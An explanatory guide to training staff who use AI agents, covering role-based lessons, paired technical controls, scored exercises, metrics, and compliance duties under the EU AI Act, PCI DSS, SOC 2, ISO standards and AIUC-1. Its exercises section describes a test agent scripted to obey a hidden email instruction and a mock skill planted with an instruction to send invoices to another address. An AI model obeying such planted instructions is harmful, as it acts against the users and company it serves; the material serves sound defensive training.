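| Agent builder | Which of the agent's actions must wait for a person? | Is this version of the skill or package safe enough to approve? | Where can I store this credential so that the model cannot read it? | Where may the agent send its output? |
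| Agent administrator | May an agent that reads outside mail also open confidential files? | Should this component stay on the approved list? | Should I revoke this credential now, even if that interrupts work? | Are the permissions on these folders tight enough to connect an agent? |

The main official guide to training programmes is NIST's Special Publication 800-50 Revision 1, *Building a Cybersecurity and Privacy Learning Program*, by Merritt, Hansche and colleagues (2024). NIST wrote it for American federal agencies, but any organisation may use it. Merritt and colleagues recommend that each lesson have a measurable outcome, stated as something the learner will be able to do. For example, "stops the agent and reports an action that nobody requested" is much easier to measure than "understands prompt injection", because someone can watch whether the learner does it.

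The guide divides staff into all users, people with privileged accounts, and people with significant security or privacy responsibilities. One person can belong to several groups. At Dana's company, everyone who gives work to an agent would take the user lessons. Builders and administrators would take those first, then their own. To connect a tool, Dana would either take the builder's lesson on supply-chain attacks first or ask a builder to connect it.

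Staff need more practice at some decisions than others. Merritt and colleagues describe a model that rates tasks by difficulty, importance and frequency to decide what to teach people with significant security responsibilities. It would work for Dana too. She already gets plenty of practice at comparing invoice amounts because she does it every day. A supplier might change its bank account only twice a year, but a mistake could cost the company a whole payment, so an exercise on bank account changes is a better use of her time.

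Training should also cover the particular agent employees use. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, May 2026 version) sets a minimum for what users should know: which actions the agent can take, what data it can access and what the users themselves are responsible for. It suggests training in addition to this minimum. One of its case studies is X0PA, a recruitment software company that teaches users where its agents tend to go wrong, for example by misinterpreting an unusual career path. Dana's lesson might show her a badly scanned invoice that the agent misread.

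IMDA also wants employees to keep the basic skills of their trade. If Dana can no longer match an invoice to an order by hand, she cannot tell whether the agent has done it correctly.

### Specific procedures or general awareness

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, argues against adding "be careful with AI" to the usual awareness course. In Zeltser's *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, he compares this advice to the old instruction to be suspicious of links and attachments, which people needed to open for their work. An AI tool that helps someone every day earns their trust, and nobody can stay sceptical of it all day long. Zeltser proposes four measures instead, only one of which is training:

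- Teach people when to escalate. If an AI tool recommends something outside normal parameters, or suggests getting around a process, the employee contacts the security team instead of debating with the tool.
- Require human confirmation for payments, permission changes and data exports, in a form that the agent cannot bypass.
- Record what the agent suggested as well as what the employee did.
- Include AI tools in security exercises, and measure whether people report strange behaviour.

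The recording matters when an agent only gives advice. Suppose Dana's agent recommends changing Northway's payment terms and she enters the change herself. The accounting system shows an ordinary action by Dana, with no sign of the agent. An investigator would probably blame her and might never look for a hidden instruction.

Zeltser is giving a professional opinion and has not tested the four measures. The phishing trials support his doubts about telling people to be vigilant, but none tested his escalation rule.

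There is also a good case for broader awareness, because a procedure covers only the situations its author thought of, and AI products change every few weeks. If Dana understands why a supplier's price list is confidential, she can make a sensible decision about a new tool that no procedure mentions. Technical controls have gaps too. The SANS Institute, which sells security training, warns that employees are "routing around" the controls and policies of companies that think they have AI under control. For example, Dana can still photograph her screen, but she might not if she knows what could happen to the data.

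To apply Zeltser's rule, an employee has to recognise what is "outside normal parameters". Dana has learned most of this from her job. She knows that Northway has never asked for payment in advance, so she would notice if the agent proposed it. The rule is less useful for technical commands, which she cannot judge.

The two positions are therefore easy to combine. Everyone gets a short explanation of each threat, so that they know what the procedures are for. Most of the training time goes to practising the procedures, because the explanation cannot be relied on to change what people do.

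### A control for each lesson

Zeltser wants engineering controls to cover what training cannot. The 2026 government guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies has a similar emphasis. It lists well over a hundred recommended practices for agents, but only one line is about workforce training, and it advises organisations to build "AI literacy".

Every lesson should therefore have a technical control that still works when someone forgets the lesson. Most controls in this table come from the six agencies, and the confirmation step comes from Zeltser.

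| Lesson | Control | What still depends on staff |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent when it does something nobody requested | A confirmation step that the agent cannot bypass, for actions with serious consequences | Noticing and reporting smaller actions |
| Ask for a review before installing anything | A block on tools and versions outside the approved list | Reviewing each new request properly |
| Keep secrets out of prompts | Credentials that expire when the job is done | Reporting secrets that turn up in old files |
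| Classify a file before an agent uses it | Data loss prevention adjusted to how agents behave | Choosing the right label |
| Give each agent only the access it needs | A register of agents and their roles, with access refused to any agent not on it | Deciding what each task needs |

IMDA also says that telling an agent not to use a tool is less reliable than removing its access to the tool, especially for risky actions. The same applies to rules for staff, such as a ban on sending passwords outside the company.

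The company should have each control in place before it trains staff to use it. Staff cannot follow a rule to use approved tools if they cannot find the list of them. Merritt and colleagues warn against using training to solve a problem that isn't a gap in knowledge or skill. If people skip reviews because each one takes three weeks, for example, the company needs faster reviews.

### When training happens

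The NIST guide includes sample rules that an organisation can adapt. One requires awareness training within 24 hours of a person receiving an account. Another requires role-based training before people with significant security responsibilities can use systems that hold sensitive information. Training before access suits agents better, because an agent could search Dana's entire mailbox within an hour of being connected. An administrator can enforce this by switching on Dana's access only when her training record shows that she has completed the right lesson.

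The six agencies recommend introducing agents in phases, with more access and autonomy in each phase. Training can follow the same phases. Dana might take one lesson before her agent is allowed to read invoices and another before it is allowed to draft payments. This keeps each lesson short and close to the work it covers.

**Every year.** Another sample rule requires an annual refresher for staff with significant security responsibilities. Anyone who misses it loses access to their account, including email, unless a security manager grants a waiver. Some laws and standards also set how often training must happen. But annual courses have shown little measurable benefit against phishing, so the company should spend most of the yearly session on exercises. It can also use the session to remove instructions that no longer match the product.

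**After a change or an incident.** Staff need new instructions when the company adds a tool, changes a policy or has a security incident. Merritt and colleagues also list audit findings and changes in the law as reasons to update training content, and note that a short, one-off session can be enough. For example, when Anthropic made auto mode the default, users who had learned to wait for a permission prompt needed to know that they would see fewer, and a five-minute message would have been enough to tell them.

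After an incident, the lesson should go to everyone who makes the kind of decision that went wrong. If a builder approved a malicious skill, everyone else who reviews skills needs to see what the builder missed. Dana needs to hear about it only if she used the skill or might request a similar one.

### Who owns and updates the content

In the NIST guide, the head of the organisation appoints a programme manager, who is responsible for designing and delivering the training. A committee of senior leaders meets the manager regularly, finds money and experts, and reviews the results. Merritt and colleagues suggest that the committee may also include employee representatives, who could point out early when a procedure doesn't fit the work.

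A mid-sized company can combine some of these jobs, but it still needs one named owner for the programme and a specialist to check each subject. At Dana's company, the training manager could own the programme. The security team would check the lessons on prompt injection and credentials, the lead agent builder those on skills and packages, and the data protection officer those on classification.

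Administrators should tell the owner before they switch on a new tool or change which permission prompts appear. Otherwise the course may keep teaching people to look for a button that no longer exists. The owner gives each version of a lesson a number and a date, which auditors may later ask for, and tests it on a few employees before releasing it. If a lesson is wrong, the owner should correct it immediately rather than wait for the annual review.

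Companies that buy their courses depend on the supplier to keep them current. When Fortune asked training companies about prompt injection for *Cybersecurity leaders scramble to educate employees on generative AI threats* (2025), only KnowBe4 answered directly, and it was still adding the subject to its courses. Suppliers have had almost two years to catch up since then, but the same delay could happen with the next type of attack. Merritt and colleagues advise buyers to consider who owns the material for future updates. A company that is allowed to edit a bought course can add its own approved tools and reporting address, and update them on the day they change.

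### Four exercises

Merritt and colleagues set out some conditions for phishing exercises that also suit the AI agent exercises below. The organisation tells staff in advance that exercises will take place at random times, its legal team checks the design, and nobody is punished or singled out for a mistake. The agent exercises use invented data in a test environment, so a mistake cannot harm live systems.

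In one exercise, the security team fills a test mailbox with about 20 invented emails, one of which contains a harmless hidden instruction, such as a request to add a meeting to the calendar. A participant asks the agent to summarise the mail, and a new meeting appears in the activity log but not in the summary. Because current models ignore most injected instructions, the team scripts the test agent to obey this one every time, so that every participant has an unrequested meeting to find.

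Dana should stop the agent, leave the email in place and report what happened. She doesn't have to find the hidden text. In some sessions the agent behaves normally, which lets the team count false alarms.

In one exercise, an agent builder reviews two mock skills for reading scanned invoices. One has three planted faults, and the other is harmless. The faulty skill requires a helper program from outside the company, requests access to the whole mailbox, and includes an instruction to send a copy of each invoice to another address. The helper program is an empty file, and the address belongs to the security team.

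The builder should reject the faulty skill, explain what is wrong with it, and approve a stated version of the harmless one. The exercise includes a harmless skill so that a builder can't get full marks by rejecting everything. Agent users do a shorter version in which a colleague recommends a skill, and they should request a review before installing it.

**Reporting and revoking a decoy credential.** A decoy credential looks like a working key but gives no access, and any attempt to use it alerts the security team. The team puts one in an old project note, and the test agent quotes it in an answer. The user should report where and when the key appeared, without copying it into the report.

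An administrator then revokes the key in a test copy of the service that issued it, creates a replacement in the vault and checks a prepared log, which contains one sign-in from an unfamiliar address. The six agencies recommend testing incident response procedures for compromised agents. This exercise tests part of such a procedure, including whether the user's report reaches the right administrator.

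**Classifying a file before an agent uses it**

Dana receives an unlabelled spreadsheet and has to choose a label, decide whether the approved agent may use the file, and say where the results may go. The first sheet shows order totals by region, but the second lists customers by name with their complaints, so the correct label is "confidential". The agent may use the file under her work account, but its output must stay inside the company. Someone who looks only at the first sheet will choose too low a label, even though the agent could read both.

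The company can score each exercise from 0 to 2. The time limits here are examples, and the company should adjust them after a first round of exercises.

| Exercise | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | Stops the agent and reports within 15 minutes | Reports later, or does not stop the agent | Does not report |
| Mock skill | Rejects the faulty skill, names all three faults and approves the harmless skill | Rejects the faulty skill but misses a fault, or rejects both skills | Approves the faulty skill |
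| Decoy credential: user | Reports within 15 minutes without repeating the key | Reports later, or repeats the key | Does not report |
| Decoy credential: administrator | Revokes the key within an hour of the report and finds the sign-in | Revokes it later, or misses the sign-in | Leaves the old key active |
| File to classify | Chooses the right label and allows only internal output | Chooses too strict a label, or allows the wrong destination | Chooses too low a label |

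Anyone who scores 0 should get help and another attempt. The programme owner should also look for patterns in the results. If most builders miss the same fault, the review checklist probably needs to change.

To compare scores over time, the company needs two versions of each exercise that are about equally hard. Half the staff take version A first and the other half take version B, then the two groups swap in the next round. If everyone took the same version first, an easier second version could look like progress, just as an easier phishing email can.

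### Measuring what people do

The NIST guide uses the Kirkpatrick model, which evaluates training at four levels: what learners think of the course (reaction), what they know afterwards (learning), what they do at work (behaviour) and what changes for the organisation (results). Completion rate measures none of these, because it shows only that people reached the end. Merritt and colleagues recommend taking a baseline measurement before the programme begins. They also suggest asking about behaviour three to six months after a lesson, when people have had time to use it.

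Four measures cover most of the decisions in the first table:

- **Time to report** is the time from an agent's unrequested action to the employee's report. The company should also record how many people reported at all, because the average leaves out everyone who never did.
- **Share of unapproved installs** is the number of tools, skills and MCP servers that staff installed without a review, divided by all installs.
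- **Secrets found in prompts** is the number that a scanner finds per 10,000 prompts. The scanner should record the type of secret but never the secret itself.
- **Agents with excess access** is the share of agents with at least one permission that their task doesn't need. Administrators can start with permissions that an agent has not used for 90 days.

Unapproved installs are the hardest to count, because the company may not know about them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Need Security Training*, Meghan Maneval of Safe Security suggests building an inventory of AI tools by asking every employee how they use AI. Employees would answer more honestly if the company promised not to punish them for unapproved installs. The company can then compare their answers with the AI tools it finds on its computers.

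IMDA adds two measures for people who approve an agent's actions: how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A low overrule rate may just mean that the agent works well. Response time can be more revealing. For example, if Dana approves a payment to a new bank account after three seconds, she has not phoned the supplier to check the account.

Some of these figures could embarrass individual employees. Merritt and colleagues similarly treat training data as sensitive because it can affect performance reviews. Reporting results by department protects individuals and still shows where a procedure is failing.

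The invented figures below are for a company with 300 agent users. In the first year, it introduced an online course. In the second, it added the exercises and several technical controls. Each time, 60 randomly chosen employees took the planted-instruction exercise.

| Measure | Before | After the course | After exercises and controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the training | 186 of 300 (62%) | 294 of 300 (98%) | 291 of 300 (97%) |
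| Reported the planted instruction | 12 of 60 (20%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Median time to report, among those who did | 95 minutes | 90 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Unapproved installs | 30 of 120 (25%) | 36 of 150 (24%) | 6 of 150 (4%) |
| Secrets per 10,000 prompts | 6 (24 in 40,000) | 6 (48 in 80,000) | 2 (16 in 80,000) |
| Agents with excess access | 18 of 40 (45%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |

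The course barely changed what people did. Three more people reported the planted instruction, which could easily be chance. The scanner found twice as many secrets, but staff also wrote twice as many prompts, so the number of secrets per prompt stayed the same. In the second year, completion fell slightly while every other measure improved. A manager who saw only the first row would wrongly conclude that the course had succeeded and that little changed in the second year.

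The second-year figures still don't show how much the exercises helped. The company had also blocked installs from outside the approved list, which probably explains most of the fall in unapproved installs and would have worked without any training. Merritt and colleagues describe a similar problem, where an organisation that requires both training and a supervisor's approval before staff use AI has to work out which one produced the results.

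The reporting figures are better evidence that the exercises worked, because no technical control made anyone send a report. However, the staff had practised on a similar test and may have learned what to expect. The company should also check whether employees now report real problems with their agents sooner.

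## Which laws and standards require the training

Whatever the trials show, a company may have to train its staff because a law, a contract or a certificate requires it. A law binds every company within its scope. A contractual standard binds a company when a customer, a bank or a public body makes it a condition of doing business. A voluntary certificate binds only companies that choose to earn it, usually to reassure customers. Some standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, are voluntary unless a customer requires them by contract.

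| Rule | Whom it binds | What it asks for | How often | The four threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 of the EU AI Act (law) | Companies that supply AI systems or use them at work, with a link to the EU | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | Not stated | None named |
| NIST SP 800-53 (binding on US federal agencies, contractual for many suppliers) | Agencies, and companies whose contracts include it | Training for all users, and more for certain roles | At the start, then at an interval the organisation sets | Supply-chain risk, in the notes on role training |
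| PCI DSS (contract) | Companies that handle payment card data | Security awareness training | On hiring and every 12 months | None named, but phishing and social engineering are |
| SOC 2 (voluntary report, often contractual) | Service companies whose customers want their controls examined | Competent staff who know their security duties | Not stated | None named as a training topic |
| ISO/IEC 27001 (certificate, often contractual) | Companies that seek certification | Competence, awareness and training | "Regular" updates | Credentials and data leakage, in separate controls |
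| ISO/IEC 42001 (certificate) | Companies that seek certification of how they manage AI | Competence and awareness | Not stated | None named in the training clauses |
| AIUC-1 (certificate) | Suppliers that want an AI agent certified | Controls on the agent and tests of it | Tests every three months | Prompt injection, secrets and data leakage, as product risks |

Almost none of these rules requires training on a particular threat to AI agents. They require the company to train people, but the company has to work out for itself that the training should cover prompt injection.

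### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025). It binds providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. If Dana's employer operates in the EU, it became a deployer when it gave her the invoice agent. The duty also covers other people who operate AI on the company's behalf, such as a temporary worker who runs the agent while Dana is on holiday.

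In July 2026 the EU replaced the whole article through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*.

| | Old Article 4 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
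| The company's duty | Take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy", to its best extent | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |
| Level each person must reach | "Sufficient", without a definition | The company need not guarantee any specific level |
| What the company must consider | Staff's knowledge, experience and training, where they use the AI, and the people it is used on | The same |
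| Help from public bodies | None in the article | The Commission publishes practical examples, and a board of member states' representatives adopts recommendations |

The change is smaller than it may look, because the old article already said "to their best extent". A company that trained its staff conscientiously probably did not break the law if one of them learned little. But a regulator could have argued that poor results across a whole department showed an insufficient level of AI literacy. That argument is much harder to make now, though a company that does nothing still breaks the law.

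The regulation's introductory text explains that legislators made the change because strict duties did not suit every kind of company and created extra paperwork, particularly for small ones. It refers to data on the burden without naming the source. The same passage calls AI literacy a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions", so the legislators still considered training important when they eased the duty. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed the outcome because the legislators kept the article.

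### Certificates, records and enforcement

The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from May 2025, is the main official guidance on how to comply with Article 4. The article does not require a certificate, though some training companies sell them. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* quotes the Commission as saying "There is no need for a certificate" and that organisations can keep an internal record of training and other guidance.

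The Commission wrote those answers about the old wording. Its advice on certificates very likely still holds, because the new duty is lighter and the Commission did not want certificates even for the old, stricter one. Its remarks about a "sufficient" level are now a less reliable guide.

National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products under EU law, enforce Article 4. According to Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As*, the Commission confirmed that they would not do so before 3 August 2026, though private claims were possible earlier. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set no fine specifically for Article 4 and left penalties to national law, so the consequences of a breach may differ between countries. Enforcement began only four months ago, so it is hard to predict how strict regulators will be. Someone harmed by an untrained employee's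 use of AI might bring a private claim, but they would still have to show that the lack of training contributed to the harm.

### Why a security course may not cover the whole duty

The AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. Security is only one part of that. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy* and the National Law Review both list what the Commission expects a programme to cover at a minimum. A course on the four threats would cover some of it:

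| What the Commission expects | Would a course on the four threats cover it? |
|---|---|
| What AI is and how it works | Partly, when it explains why a model can mistake data for instructions |
| Which AI the company uses | Yes, if it includes the approved tools |
| Opportunities and dangers | Only the security dangers |
| Whether the company is a provider or a deployer | Probably not |
| The risks of the particular systems in use | Only the security risks |
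| Differences in staff's knowledge and in how they use AI | Yes, if each role has its own lessons |

The largest gap concerns the people affected by the AI. Both versions of Article 4 require the company to consider the people it uses the system on. Suppose a recruiter at Dana's company asks an agent to rank job applicants. A security course would prepare the recruiter for an application containing a hidden instruction, but it would not explain that, even without an attacker, the agent might rank someone lower for taking two years off to care for a parent.

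Article 4 does not mention security, so a general AI course could satisfy it without covering stolen tokens or malicious skills. A company that complies therefore cannot assume that its staff know when to stop an agent.

A company with a good security course therefore needs a short supplement. For Dana, it could cover what the invoice agent is good at, the mistakes it makes when nobody is attacking it, and who is harmed if she accepts a wrong answer. The recruiter would need more, because the agent's errors could deny someone a job. A written guide or a session with the agent's builder could also count, because the Commission's phrase is "trainings and/or other guiding initiatives". The Commission's guidance is not law, and a court could read the article differently.

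### General security rules that reach agent users

Laws and standards required security training long before companies had AI agents. Most of them refer to people and systems in general, so they also apply to employees who work through an agent. Some laws cover particular industries. In the US, the HIPAA health privacy rules require a security awareness and training programme for the whole workforce of a hospital or health insurer. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cybersecurity training at companies in sectors such as energy, transport and some kinds of manufacturing.

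**NIST SP 800-53** is the American government's catalogue of security controls, now in its fifth revision. Federal agencies must apply the controls that fit their systems, and many suppliers accept the same controls in their contracts. Three of them concern training:

- AT-2 covers everyone who uses the organisation's systems, including managers and contractors. They need training when they start, again at an interval the organisation chooses, and whenever a system change requires it. The organisation also has to work lessons from security incidents into the content.
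- AT-3 adds training for people in particular roles, before they get access or begin the work. Its explanatory notes mention supply-chain risk.
- AT-4 requires the organisation to keep individual training records.

Connecting an agent to the company's mail is a system change by any ordinary reading, so AT-2 gives an agency a reason to teach users about it without waiting for the yearly course. AT-3 fits agent builders and administrators best. Under AT-3, the person who decides which folders an agent may search would need training first. NIST's guide to learning programmes, by Merritt and colleagues, explains how to meet the catalogue's requirements.

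Clause 7.2 of the 2022 edition of **ISO/IEC 27001** requires a company to decide what competence people need when their work affects information security, make sure they have it, and keep evidence. Clause 7.3 requires that they know the security policy, how they contribute to security, and what happens if they do not follow the rules. Control 6.3 in the standard's annex calls for training suited to each person's job, with regular updates, but sets no interval. A company can leave out a control in the annex only if it gives a justification.

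Two other controls in the annex relate closely to the threats in an agent course. Control 5.17 includes advising staff on how to handle passwords and other authentication information, which would naturally include not pasting them into a chat. Control 8.12 requires measures against data leakage on systems and networks, but not training. A certified company that uses agents also has to assess its risks. If it concludes that prompt injection is a serious risk, it will struggle to justify not teaching the staff who run the agents about it.

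**PCI DSS**, the payment card industry's security standard, applies to companies through their contracts with banks and card companies. Section 12.6 of version 4.0.1 sets the most specific training schedule of any rule in this section. Staff must have security training when they join and at least once every 12 months. Every 12 months, they must also confirm that they have read and understood the security policy, and the company must review the training programme to account for new threats.

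The training has to cover phishing, social engineering and the acceptable use of devices and software. The list of threats is open-ended, so a company can add prompt injection, ideally at the yearly review. Shadow AI fits well under acceptable use. A separate requirement, 6.2.2, calls for yearly secure-coding training for developers who write the company's own software, which would include many agent builders.

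PCI DSS covers people who can affect the security of card data, which may not include everyone in the company. Dana pays suppliers by bank transfer, so she might not be covered. If an administrator connected her agent to the system that stores customers' card payments, she could be covered even though her job hadn't changed. Administrators should therefore check who needs training whenever they widen an agent's access.

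In a **SOC 2** examination, an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls against criteria published by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and writes a report for the company's customers. ControlForge's *SOC 2* lists competence and the internal communication of responsibilities among the criteria. For each criterion, the AICPA gives "points of focus", which are examples of what a good control might include. They mention technical training and a security awareness programme. A company doesn't have to follow every point of focus, but without any security training it would need another convincing way to meet the criteria.

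The SOC 2 criteria may soon refer to AI directly. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that an October draft adds points of focus on AI governance, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the management of data used to train models, among other subjects. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, with earlier adoption allowed.

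Until then, the 2017 criteria remain in force, with points of focus revised in 2022, as Tevora (2026) noted in August. The draft would give an accountant a reason to examine how a company deals with prompt manipulation, but it would not require the company to train staff on it. A company could respond with technical controls alone. Those controls would deserve most of the accountant's attention anyway, because staff can see so few injections.

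### ISO/IEC 42001 and competence with AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how a company should manage the AI it develops or uses, much as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. An accredited body can certify that a company follows the standard, but certification is voluntary.

Its clauses 7.2 and 7.3 closely follow those of the security standard but apply to AI. Under 7.2, the company must decide what competence people need if their work affects how its AI performs, and make sure they have it through education, training or experience. It must also check whether any training worked and keep evidence of their competence. Under 7.3, people who work for the company must know its AI policy, how they contribute to managing AI well, and what happens if they ignore the requirements.

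Clause 7.2 is about competence, so attending a course is not enough. If the company relies on Dana to notice a wrong account number before a payment goes out, her work requires that competence. The company could show that she has it with an exercise, or with her record of matching invoices before the company used the agent. The clause also allows people who already have the skill to skip the course.

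A company with both certificates can run one training programme and sort the lessons by subject. A lesson on reporting leaked keys helps meet the security standard, one on checking an agent's figures helps meet the AI standard, and one on stopping an agent that does something unrequested helps meet both. Because 42001 covers the company's management of AI as a whole, its certificate is weak evidence that a particular agent resists attack.

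### AIUC-1, a certificate for the agent

AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, is meant to fill that gap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The risks it covers include prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents.

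The audit firm Schellman describes how a supplier gets the certificate. AIUC first helps the supplier close any gaps in its policies and technical controls. It then attacks the agent to test for prompt injection, data leakage, unsafe tool calls and other failures. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists several of the requirements, including third-party tests at least every three months for harmful outputs and for answers outside the agent's purpose.

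AIUC also reviews the standard every quarter. The July 2026 revision added two requirements that match threats in this field, A008 on secrets and B010 on code that an agent generates. Both set rules for what the agent does with a key or a script, so a supplier could meet them without training anyone.

E010, which requires an acceptable use policy, relates more closely to staff behaviour. myctrl.tools' *Establish AI acceptable use policy* reproduces a version from before the spring. In that version, the requirement is mandatory, applies to every kind of agent and recurs every 12 months. The supplier has to define what end users must not do, such as attempting injections, extracting data without permission or misusing customer data. It also needs a way to detect violations. The typical evidence is a policy document, which can be part of the terms of service.

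E010 produces a document that users are supposed to follow but may never read. It also addresses people who might abuse the agent more than people like Dana, who might not notice someone else abusing it. The requirements change every quarter, so a company that needs the exact current wording should get it from AIUC rather than from a copy.

More importantly, the certificate belongs to the supplier. If Dana's employer buys a certified agent, it gets some evidence about how the agent behaves under attack, but none about whether Dana knows what to do when the agent adds a strange recipient. The employer must still meet its own duty under Article 4. A company that wants a certificate covering its workforce needs a different scheme, for example HITRUST, a security certification scheme with a draft requirement for yearly AI security training for people in AI roles.

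### Objections to AIUC-1

Zeltser thinks the certificate is useful evidence that somebody tested the agent, but he has three objections to how it works.

First, the supplier sets the scope of the certificate. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which one to certify, including the tools and data it works with. A supplier might certify an agent that reads uploaded invoices, then sell Dana's employer a version that also reads incoming mail. The certificate would be genuine, but it would not cover incoming mail, which is how most attackers would try to reach her agent.

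The supplier also chooses its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser writes that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and does not advise the companies it audits. However, AIUC helps companies close gaps and then runs the tests itself.

Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, whereas outside bodies oversee certification under ISO/IEC 42001. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

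AIUC does not seem to have answered Zeltser directly, but its founders respond to this kind of criticism by arguing that insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because it would lose money if certified agents failed. Rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated, but the strength of AIUC's incentive depends on who pays the claims. If another insurer bore most of the losses, AIUC would suffer mainly later, when that insurer raised its prices or withdrew. The argument also does not apply to certified agents that are not insured through AIUC.

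In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, AIUC recommends that "functionally independent" people review important AI systems. It adds that the rules need not prescribe a particular certification framework. That is a reasonable position for a company that could have lobbied for its own standard. However, the submission doesn't show whether AIUC's tests are independent enough.

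Some circumstances have changed since Zeltser wrote. He named Schellman as the first accredited auditor, and in November the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced that it had become another. More auditors give suppliers more choice, which could strengthen his second objection. In October, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the AICPA had joined AIUC to offer a certification for AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The AICPA's involvement gives the standard some outside authority, which it lacked before, but does not by itself remove AIUC's interest in selling insurance.

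Zeltser advises buyers to ask exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also advises them to request the results of the latest quarterly test, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and to look closely at the controls on safety and society, where documents alone can be enough to pass. He suggests asking whether the supplier is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 as well.

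### Fitting several rules into one programme

Suppose Dana's employer has a factory in Germany, takes card payments in a small web shop, and holds ISO/IEC 27001 because two large customers insist on it. Three sets of training duties apply, but it doesn't need three courses. Its programme owner can start from the strictest schedule and add whatever content the other rules require:

| Staff | Lessons | Timing | Rule behind it |
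|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who uses an agent | What the agent does, its usual mistakes and the people it affects | Before access, and after major changes | Article 4, though the timing is the company's choice |
| Everyone who uses an agent | The four threats, and how to report a problem | Before access, with regular updates | ISO/IEC 27001, based on the company's own risk assessment |
| Staff who can affect card data | The same security lessons, plus phishing and acceptable use | On hiring and every 12 months | PCI DSS |
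| Builders who write software for the web shop's payments | Secure coding, including the review of AI-written code | Every 12 months | PCI DSS |

The company could give everyone the yearly schedule, which is simpler to run but costs more of the staff's time.

The owner should note beside each lesson which rule it serves, including the edition or version. When the AICPA or another body changes its text, the owner can find the affected lessons without rereading the whole course. The notes also help prevent the common mistake of cutting the only lesson that covers a requirement when shortening the programme. For example, a lesson on how the agent treats job applicants may look unnecessary in a security course, but it may be the only one that covers that part of Article 4.

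## What auditors examine as evidence of training

A company that trains its staff because of a law, a contract or a certificate may have to prove to an auditor that it did so. The auditor could be an accountant preparing a SOC 2 report, an assessor for a certification scheme, a large customer or the company's own internal audit team. Auditors treat training as a control, which is their term for any measure meant to reduce a risk. They check whether the control makes sense and whether people carry it out.

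### Design and operation

Suppose Dana's employer adopts a rule on 1 March that nobody gets access to an agent before completing the lessons for their role, and that everyone repeats the lessons once a year.

An auditor can judge the design of this rule from documents by asking whether it would keep untrained people away from AI agents if everyone followed it. A rule that covers employees but not agency workers fails this check, however carefully people apply it.

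To judge whether a training rule was followed, the auditor needs evidence from a whole period. For example, for everyone who received access between March and August, the auditor compares the date of access with the date on the training record, which shows who completed which version of a course. SOC 2 reports come in two types for this reason. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period of months. A Type 1 report can therefore show a customer that the supplier had a sensible training rule, but not whether anyone took the course.

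Under the 2026 assessment handbook for the HITRUST certification scheme, an assessor can count a new policy only after it has been in force for 60 days, and a new control only after 90 days. Until then, the assessor scores the situation as it was before the change, with no partial credit. Training everyone the week before the assessment therefore doesn't improve a company's score.

The handbook also requires less evidence for automated controls than for manual ones. When software blocks access for anyone without a training record, the assessor can inspect the setting and confirm with one example that it works, rather than examining the full sample of cases needed when an administrator checks records by hand.

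### One audit, step by step

In this invented example, an auditor visits Dana's employer in September to check the rule.

1. The auditor turns the rule into questions with yes-or-no answers. Did this person complete the lessons for their role? Did they do so before they got access?
2. The training manager supplies the population, which is the full list of people the rule covers. It has 300 names.
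3. The auditor picks a random sample of 25 and does not announce the names in advance.
4. For each person, the auditor takes the access date from the sign-in system and the completion date and course version from the training records. Using two systems makes it harder for anyone to tidy up the evidence.
5. The auditor lists the exceptions, meaning the cases that break the rule. There is one: a warehouse planner used an agent for nine days before completing the lessons.
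6. The auditor looks for the cause. An administrator had switched on the planner's access by hand because a manager was in a hurry. The written finding states the rule, what happened, why it happened and what could go wrong as a result. The company replies with a correction, a named owner and a deadline.

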